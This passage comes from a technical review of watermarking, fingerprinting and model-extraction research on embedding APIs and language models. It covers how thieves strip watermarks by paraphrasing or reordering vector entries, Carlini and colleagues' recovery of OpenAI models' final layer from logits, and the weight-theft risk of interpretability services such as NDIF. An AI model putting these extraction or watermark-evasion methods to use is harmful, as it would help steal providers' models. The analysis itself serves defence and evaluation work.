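WARDEN repairs the watermark by dividing the trigger words among several secret vectors, so the thief has to find and remove all of them. The provider tests the suspected copy against each vector separately and counts a match with any one as evidence of copying. With more secret vectors, the thief could reconstruct them less completely, and at least one survived more often.

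However, every extra secret vector is another chance for a false accusation. If each test wrongly accuses an innocent service with probability α, and the *R* tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^R$$

With five secret vectors, this is 2.5% for α = 0.005 and 23% for α = 0.05. Shetty, Teng and colleagues acknowledge that p-values can falsely flag unwatermarked models when there are many secret vectors, and recommend also checking the size of the gap. A provider could divide its threshold by *R*, which would keep the overall risk at or below α but make weak watermarks harder to detect.

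### Paraphrased inputs and a secret matrix

Trigger words also fail if a thief rewords the texts before sending them. *WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024) tested an attack in which the thief obtains vectors for several paraphrases of each text and trains the copy on their average. A trigger word may appear in only some of the paraphrases, which weakens its effect on the average. The thief has to buy about three to five vectors for each text, and the attack lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

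AUC measures how well the owner could still detect WARDEN after paraphrasing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trigger text looks more watermarked than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. With GPT-3.5 paraphrases, AUC fell from 97.4% to 68.9% on Enron, from 86.8% to 75.9% on SST2 and from 98.1% to 79.4% on MIND. It stayed at 100% on AG News, which has the longest texts. Paraphrases of long texts have more room for new trigger words, which partly replace the ones that disappear.

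An AUC of 70% would still give the owner useful evidence. If the owner compares 100 trigger texts with 100 ordinary ones, and each text is an independent test, an AUC that high would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The trigger texts aren't independent, because they all draw on the same few trigger words, so the evidence is weaker than that. But paraphrasing seems to have made the watermark harder to detect without removing it.

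Shetty, Xu and Lau then proposed WET, which has no trigger words. The provider multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix *T* and scales the result to length one. In their main tests, vectors keep their 1,536 entries, and each new entry is a weighted sum of 25 original entries. To test a suspected copy, the provider applies the inverse of *T* to the copy's vectors and compares the results with its own unwatermarked vectors for the same texts. If the copy was trained on the watermarked vectors, the two sets should closely match.

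Paraphrasing doesn't help the thief, because multiplying by a matrix and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}T e_i = T\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}e_i\right)$$

Scaling each vector to length one only changes how much each paraphrase contributes to the average. WET's AUC was 100% on all four datasets, with or without paraphrasing, and one text was enough for a test. The comparison vectors had a watermark from a different matrix, so these scores measure how well the owner can tell its own matrix from another. This test is easier to arrange than one on encoders that were not copied.

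WET has two weaknesses. Each row of its matrix is a shifted copy of the first, so anyone who recovers one row can reconstruct the rest. The test also depends on the order of the entries, and the thief can change that order.

### Regions of meaning instead of words

*RegionMarker* (2025) replaces trigger words with regions of the embedding space. The provider adds a watermark to a text's vector if the text falls in one of these regions. A paraphrase has nearly the same meaning as the original, so it usually falls in the same region and gets the same watermark.

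In *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that watermarking by region could cause false accusations. Texts in one region share a topic, and an innocent encoder may place that topic close to the region's secret vector. They re-created RegionMarker from its published description, since no official code was available, and tested it on copies made from unwatermarked vectors. The re-creation wrongly detected a watermark on three of the four datasets, with p-values below 0.006 on Enron and below 10⁻¹⁰ on AG News and MIND. The original may behave better, but the result shows that the layout of the embedding space alone can produce a tiny p-value.

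Their own scheme, GeoMark, uses a single secret vector *w*, the embedding of a real text. The provider picks five anchor points far from *w* and from one another, and watermarks the 4% of texts closest to each anchor. Up to a fifth of all vectors therefore move towards *w*:

$$e'=\frac{e+0.4\,w}{\|e+0.4\,w\|}$$

Because the anchors are far from *w*, an encoder not trained on watermarked embeddings is unlikely to place texts near the anchors unusually close to *w*. On unwatermarked copies, GeoMark's p-values were all above 0.38. When the researchers chose the anchors at random, some individual tests gave p-values below the 0.05 threshold.

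They also compared GeoMark with WARDEN, WET and EspeW, a watermark that changes only selected entries of each vector. The table shows on how many of the four datasets the owner could still detect the watermark.

| Thief's countermeasure | WARDEN | EspeW | WET | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Removing the shared direction | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Paraphrasing by translation and back | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
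| Paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Shifting the order of the entries | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dropping a third of the entries | 4 | 4 | Test not possible | 4 |

WARDEN does better here than its reputation suggests. Even after paraphrasing, the owner detected its watermark in seven of eight cases, which fits the argument that an AUC of 70% can still yield strong evidence. WET fails completely when the thief shifts each embedding's entries by 100 places. An owner could try undoing all 1,536 possible shifts, but if the thief reorders the entries at random, there are far too many possible orders to try.

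GeoMark passed every test, but its own developers ran those tests, using a lenient threshold and countermeasures designed for older schemes. It would still pass them all under EmbMarker's threshold of 0.005, since its highest p-value was below 0.002. A thief who knows how GeoMark works may find a better way to remove it.

The utility tests for EmbMarker, WARDEN, WET and GeoMark use classification, which tolerates altered vectors better than search does. GeoMark makes a fifth of all texts more similar to the same secret vector, which could move unrelated documents higher in search results. With WET, the average similarity between an original vector and its watermarked version is close to zero, so a customer with an existing search index would have to embed every document again. Shetty, Xu and Lau acknowledge that watermarking needs tests on harder tasks such as search.

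### A fingerprint that survives rotation, scaling and translation

A provider that never added a watermark can still look for a fingerprint. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents POSTER, a method that treats the embeddings of several thousand inputs as a cloud of points. A thief can rotate, enlarge or move the cloud without much harm to downstream classifiers, as long as the classifiers are retrained, but these changes don't alter the cloud's shape.

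The owner embeds the same *N* inputs with its own encoder and with the suspect's. If *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the two vectors for input *i*, the owner looks for the scale α, rotation *R* and shift *d* that bring the clouds closest together:

$$\min_{\alpha,R,d}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\alpha R p_i+d-q_i\|^2$$

The remaining distance is the fingerprint score. The owner compares it with the distances from the aligned suspect to three other encoders, which in the tests were variants of the owner's encoder. If the suspect is much closer to the original than to the variants, the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy.

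Zhang and colleagues tested two face-recognition encoders and the same OpenAI text model, using 5,000 inputs. Every copy met their threshold of 0.001. After a random mixture of rotation, scaling and shifting, the average squared distance between the clouds ranged from 25 to 329. Alignment reduced it to 0.3 or less, about the same as for an undisguised copy.

The result depends heavily on the number of inputs. With 1,000 texts, no text copy met the threshold, and the p-value on AG News was 0.3. With 2,000 texts, all four copies did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger samples giving stronger statistics, but a more specific explanation may be the size of the vectors. Part of the alignment involves finding the centre and radius of a sphere. For vectors with 1,536 entries, this means solving for 1,537 unknowns, and 1,000 texts give too few equations. The face vectors have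 128 entries, and so 129 unknowns. As this explanation predicts, the aligned face copies were closer to the variants than to the original at 100 images, but closer to the original at 200.

The paper reports no test on an independently trained encoder, and the method may be biased toward identifying one as a copy. The owner aligns the suspect with the original encoder, then uses the same alignment to measure the suspect's distance from the variants. A rotation of 1,536-entry vectors has about 1.2 million adjustable parameters, all chosen here to bring the suspect closer to the original. Even an unrelated encoder could therefore end up closer to the original than to the variants. Aligning the suspect separately with each encoder would be fairer, but the owner would still need to know how often the corrected test wrongly identifies independently trained encoders as copies.

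Two encoders can also be similar without either being copied from the other. Two companies may fine-tune the same public backbone on overlapping data. Their encoders might then produce similar point clouds, but they are unlikely to share a random secret vector.

Zhang and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that existing watermarks fail when the thief transforms the vectors, which is only partly right. They analyze EmbMarker with a fixed secret vector and ignore the version in which the suspect model embeds a secret text, which still works after a rotation. They also say that scaling defeats WET, but WET's test uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length. Shifting every vector by the same amount does change cosine similarities, so this remains a problem for both watermarks.

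### Backdoors and training data in image encoders

Watermarks for image encoders usually work by planting a backdoor in the encoder. SSLGuard (2022) trains the encoder so that images with a secret pattern produce vectors that a private decoder turns into a secret key. During training, the owner also makes practice copies of the encoder and adjusts the watermark so that copies inherit it. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it images with the pattern and decodes the vectors to check for the key.

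Whether a backdoor watermark survives depends on how the thief copies the encoder. When Sha and colleagues used Cont-Steal to copy a watermarked encoder, the detection score fell from 0.998 for the target to 0.130 for the copy, close to the baseline of 0.095.

A likely reason is that the thief's photos don't contain the secret pattern, so the thief never sees how the target responds to it. EmbMarker's triggers, by contrast, are ordinary words that appear in the thief's own texts. An image watermark triggered by ordinary content, as GeoMark's text watermark is, might survive copying better.

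In dataset inference, the owner compares the suspect encoder's vectors for the owner's private training images with its vectors for similar new images. An encoder tends to encode images it trained on slightly differently, and a copy may inherit some of this difference even if it never saw those images. But Dziedzic and colleagues found that the signal is weak.

The thief can also weaken dataset inference by training the copy a little further. In Cont-Steal's tests, fine-tuning lowered the copy's score from 0.412 to 0.17, while an unrelated encoder scored 0.11. That leaves about a fifth of the original difference between the copy and the unrelated encoder. An owner with many images might still detect the difference, but would need to test more than one unrelated encoder to learn how much their scores vary.

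The method also requires training data that other people don't have. Many encoders learn from ImageNet or from photos on the public web, so two companies could easily have trained on the same images without either copying the other's encoder.

### What a positive test could support in a dispute

A reliable watermark match would be good evidence that a suspect encoder learned from the provider's vectors. It wouldn't show who bought those vectors or whether they broke a contract. EmbMarker gives every customer the same watermark, so a match can't identify the account. If the embeddings that Cohere published for researchers had contained a watermark, an encoder trained on them would show it even if its developer had never used the API. The provider would still need account records, licence terms or other evidence of how the developer got the vectors.

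The provider would also have to show that it chose the secret in advance, because someone who already has the suspect's outputs could try thousands of word lists and vectors until one gave a low p-value. Depositing a sealed, dated copy of the secret with a third party would rule this out. Revealing the secret during the dispute is also risky, because Shetty, Teng and colleagues found that a thief who knows all of WARDEN's secret vectors can remove the watermark.

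The threshold matters more if the provider tests many services. If the p-values are correct, testing 200 innocent services would produce about ten false accusations at a threshold of 0.05 and about one at 0.005. The control results for EmbMarker, WARDEN and the re-created RegionMarker suggest that actual error rates could be higher.

In the papers on EmbMarker, WARDEN, WET, GeoMark and POSTER, the researchers tested only copies they had made themselves, and none of the papers describes a real dispute in which a provider used a watermark test. Shetty, Teng and colleagues say that watermarks make lawsuits possible after an attack, but a court would probably want results from encoders whose history the tester didn't know, including independently trained ones that share a backbone or training data with the original.

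## From embedding endpoints to services that return a language model's activations

An embedding API returns an internal vector by design, but a text-generation API can also reveal one through the scores the model uses to choose each word. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, presented at ICML, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used such scores to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in total. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness that year.

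### How a model's scores reveal its hidden state

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network turns the text so far into a final hidden state *h*, then multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden state has numbers. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, computes 32,000 logits, one for each token, from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

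Suppose a toy model has a five-word vocabulary and a hidden state of two numbers. For three prompts, the hidden states are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The model computes each word's logit by taking the dot product of the hidden state and the word's row of *W*. The row for "lamp" is (1, −1), so its logit for the third prompt is 1 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 4.

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
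|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| lamp | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| clock | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| chair | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| vase | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

An attacker who sees only the logits will notice that, in every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second. The logits for a fourth prompt would also be some combination of the first two columns. Five logits could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the hidden state must have two entries. The number of independent ways is the rank of the table of logits, which equals the width of the hidden state.

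A real attack needs slightly more prompts than the hidden state has entries. Rounding errors add small variations in every direction, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the variation drops sharply to the level of rounding error. This gave the hidden state's width to within one or two for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, which they attributed to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

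The attacker can also build a substitute for *W* by placing the first two columns of logits side by side. If *G* is the matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states, the substitute is *WG*. The attacker doesn't know *G* and can't work it out from the logits, because for any invertible matrix *G*

$$z = Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

With the substitute, the three hidden states become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), which reproduces every logit. The attacker has therefore found *W* up to an invertible matrix, and can compute the hidden state for any later prompt in these new coordinates. An API that returned every logit would in effect be an embedding API, since a downstream classifier could learn from the new coordinates about as well as from the originals.

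### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit, so they reconstructed the logits from more limited outputs. Recovering Ada's matrix this way took fewer than 20 million very short queries.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
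| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The abstract by Carlini and colleagues gives an estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that figure applies only to the "instruct" version. To keep the last three models' weights secure, the researchers didn't recover their matrices. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

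OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also suggest defences such as adding noise to the logits and padding the final layer with fake dimensions. In one test, padding made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

The attack didn't recover any layer below *W*, and those layers hold nearly all of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, *W* has 131 million entries (32,000 × 4,096), about 2% of the model, and in LLaMA 65B its share is 0.4%. Someone who has only *W* can't generate text, because the missing layers compute the hidden state that *W* multiplies. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer alone.

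### NDIF runs a researcher's experiment inside the model

Some services let outside users read many more hidden states than this attack could infer. Their main users study interpretability, or how a network computes its answers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large models for this research. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library.

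*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together. A researcher writes ordinary-looking code that reads or changes values inside a model. NNsight records these operations without running them and sends them to NDIF. The server inserts them between the model's own steps, runs everything, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

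In their example, the researcher sets three neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value while the model completes "The truth is the", which changes the completion from "truth" to "lie". The researcher saves only the model's output but could save hidden states instead. An example on PyPI, the index of Python packages, saves the output of one GPT-2 layer for a ten-token text, which returns ten vectors of 768 numbers.

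NDIF serves models whose weights are already public. NDIF's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and the largest model on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers can also request other models. Access is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the computing is for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, who register through CILogin, a login service for academic institutions.

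The protections that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe mostly keep users from interfering with one another. For example, an experiment works on a copy of the model's parameters, so it can't change the version that others are using. That would do little to keep a closed model secret, since a thief wants a copy of the parameters. NDIF doesn't have this problem with its current models, because anyone allowed to use one may also download it.

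In Petals, an older system for sharing large models, volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. A researcher who wants to change a hidden state has to receive it, alter it on their own computer and send it back. NDIF can do the same experiment on the server and return only the result, such as the difference between two logits. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues chose this design for speed, but it also means that far less of the model's internal data has to leave the server.

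### Goodfire's move from a public API to private customers

In December 2024 the company Goodfire launched Ember, which it called the first hosted interpretability API. It supported Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ember was closer to an embedding API than NDIF is, because customers got a key from Goodfire's platform and did not need a research affiliation.

Ember returned feature activations instead of raw hidden states. The features came from sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had trained, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active "features". Each feature often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as jokes. Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide shows that customers could see which features were active at each token, export their activations as a matrix for machine learning, and look at next-token logits.

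A list of features can still reveal most of a hidden state. Each feature has a direction in the model's hidden space, and the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results. If "jokes" has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, and "shopping" has direction (1, 0) and strength 1, the sum is (2.2, 1.6), which approximates the original vector. Goodfire planned to publish its autoencoders, which would let anyone do this calculation for Llama. A provider of a closed model would have to keep the directions secret to prevent this, but a thief could still train a copy to predict the feature strengths directly.

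Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* describes removing features linked to harmful content, filtering inputs and outputs, and considering requests from safety researchers who wanted access to the removed features. These measures address misuse, and theft wasn't a concern because Meta had already released the weights of both models.

Goodfire deprecated the API in February 2026, according to AI Engineer. Its current product, Silico, is for companies that want to study and improve their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* says access is available only on request, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month. The customer already owns the model, so the risk of theft comes from trusting Goodfire with it. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that an independent security audit found no exceptions.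 The audit is evidence about how Goodfire protects customers' data, but it doesn't measure how much a model's outputs reveal about the model.

### A proposal for closed models

The risk of theft would become real if a company gave outsiders this kind of access to a model it keeps private. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes doing this for research and safety audits. Bau, one of NDIF's developers, argues that independent researchers can't study the most important systems if companies keep them closed, but that a company can never recall weights it has released. He cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make child sexual abuse material after its developer published the weights.

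Bau's plan builds on a proposal by Bucknall and Trager for structured access, which gives outsiders more access than a normal API does without giving them the model. NNsight would provide a common interface, and several hosts would run the models. Some hosts would specialise in protecting closed weights. Others would be neutral organisations, because a company that has adapted a model with its own valuable data may not want to share that data with a competing developer.

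NDIF still serves only open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge the lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation. They encourage companies to adopt the system and say they could do so without revealing their parameters, but they don't demonstrate this on a closed model.

### One vector per text, or one for every token and layer

The two kinds of service give a potential thief quite different material.

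| | Embedding API | Access to a closed model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for one text | One, after pooling | Up to one per token at every layer |
| What the user controls | The input | The input and, on a system like NDIF, steps inside the model |
| Who gets access | Almost anyone who pays | Researchers and auditors under contract, in Bau's proposal |
| What the owner sells | The vector itself | Text, which takes the whole network to produce |

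The texts that Tamber and colleagues sent to OpenAI averaged 74 tokens, and the API returned 3,072 numbers for each. For a text of that length, a language model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers would produce 5,920 hidden states, or about 48 million numbers. Many would be redundant, since each layer changes the previous layer's hidden state only modestly and nearby tokens share much of their context. Still, the user would see the intermediate steps of the computation, which an embedding API hides.

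Researchers sometimes have legitimate reasons to collect activations in very large quantities. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting one layer's hidden states for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, to train a sparse autoencoder. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes. An eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second, so the job needed about 480 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,400 at an assumed $3 per hour. If the host allows it, collecting activations is therefore cheap compared with developing such a model.

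Theft is also harder to recognise when a service returns activations. A researcher training an autoencoder and a thief training a copy of the model would both send large, varied collections of text and save the hidden states. A defence like B4B, which adds more noise as an account's queries cover more of the embedding space, would degrade the results for both.

### Which findings about encoders carry over

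Neither the researchers who attacked encoders nor Carlini and colleagues tried to copy a text generator, so applying their results to services that return activations is an inference.

The basic method very likely works on hidden states too, because a hidden state is a vector and an attacker can train a network to reproduce it in the same way as an embedding. Distillation methods such as FitNets already train networks to match hidden states. The encoder results apply most directly to an attacker who wants only good vectors for search or classification. That attacker could use the last token's hidden state as an embedding, as many developers do with open language models, and copy only the layers needed to produce it.

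Returning activations would weaken one limit on encoder theft. Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only a ReLU network's inputs and outputs can't determine its weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. That argument no longer applies if the attacker can see each neuron's inputs and outputs, since those different weights give different values inside the network. Some parts of a transformer are matrix multiplications, and enough pairs of inputs and outputs determine a matrix exactly. Access to the inputs and outputs of every component would therefore reveal much more than access to one hidden state per layer.

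The low prices for copying embedding models don't carry over to language models. Tamber and colleagues trained copies with up to 340 million parameters for under $300, but those copies only had to place texts near related ones. A copy of a leading language model has to write code, follow instructions and reason through long problems, so it would probably need to be very large, and training it would cost far more than collecting the vectors. An attacker who copied the hidden states of one middle layer would also still lack the layers above it.

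Small errors also matter more in a generator. If a copy chooses the same next token as its target 99% of the time, and each choice is independent, the chance that it writes the same 200-token answer is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The other 87% of answers aren't necessarily wrong, since a different answer may be just as good. But after one different token, the copy is continuing a text that its target didn't write, and later errors can build on earlier ones. An embedding model returns its vector in one step, so its errors can't accumulate this way.

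A thief can also imitate a language model from its text alone, as Anthropic says three companies tried to do with Claude. The added risk of returning hidden states is therefore how much better a thief can copy the model with them than with text alone. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks that extract internal details are more dangerous than ordinary distillation. Researchers could measure the added risk by training two imitations of an open language model on the same prompts, one from the model's text and the other from both its text and hidden states. Sha and colleagues made a similar comparison for image models and found that embeddings helped most when the attacker's photos differed from the target's training data. An attacker copying a language model can choose relevant text, so hidden states might help less.

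### What download limits would stop

Companies have reason to protect details about a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI withheld even GPT-4's size from its report on the model, partly because of competition, and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A service that returned even one raw hidden state would reveal the model's width, because the two are the same length. A company that wants to keep such details secret would have to return processed results instead, or accept the disclosure and forbid researchers to publish it.

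Bau thinks technical limits and contracts can contain the larger risk. The contracts would forbid users from extracting weights, and the host would limit how much data leaves the server. Since researchers could do most of their work on the server, they would not need to download much. Bau suggests setting the limit so low that taking a very large model's weights would require all the users' combined bandwidth for many months, which an attentive host would notice.

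If a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and such a limit is set so that the host's 100 users would together need six months to download it, each user can download about 111 megabytes a day. That is enough for about 6,800 hidden states of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number. The table shows how long one user would need to collect different amounts of data. The comparisons are only about quantity, since these attacks copied much smaller encoders.

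| What one user downloads | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 49 years |
| 5,000 hidden states, as many vectors as StolenEncoder bought from Clarifai | 82 MB | Less than a day |
| 100,000 hidden states, as in the small attack on Cohere's model | 1.6 GB | 15 days |
| 9.2 million hidden states, as in the full attack on Cohere's model | 151 GB | 3.7 years |
| 3 billion hidden states, as many as Goodfire collected | 49 TB | About 1,200 years |

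The limit works well against theft of the weights, including attempts to calculate them from activations. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries. To determine it from ordinary inputs and outputs, an attacker needs at least 8,192 pairs of vectors. These pairs contain 134 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix. The limit protects less against functional copies, because they don't have to contain all the information in the weights. How much less depends on the number of hidden states needed to make a useful copy of a language model, which can't be determined from the attacks on encoders.

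Server-side computing also creates a way around the limit. NNsight lets researchers run training loops on the server. If the host of a closed model allowed this, a thief could train the copy there, using any number of hidden states, and download only the result. A copy with 340 million parameters, the size Tamber and colleagues used, takes up 680 megabytes, which one user could download in just over six days. A copy large enough to rival a leading language model would take longer to download, and training it would need so much computing that the host should notice, but training a smaller model to copy one particular ability might go unnoticed.

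A host can't simply ban downloads of trained networks, because many researchers want them too. One such network, a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for an 8,192-number hidden state, has about 1.1 billion parameters and takes up 2.1 gigabytes. The host would have to inspect what each user had trained or keep autoencoders on the server as well. Audits would be easier to restrict. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested may need only the accuracy of a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The host could return that number and keep the activations and the classifier.

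Contracts and identity checks would deter users of a service that returns activations more than they deter users of an embedding API, because a university or auditing firm has a reputation to protect and can be sued. They wouldn't stop someone who has stolen a researcher's login. We can't tell from NDIF's record how well any of these safeguards would work against a determined thief, because its models can be downloaded and nobody needs to steal them.
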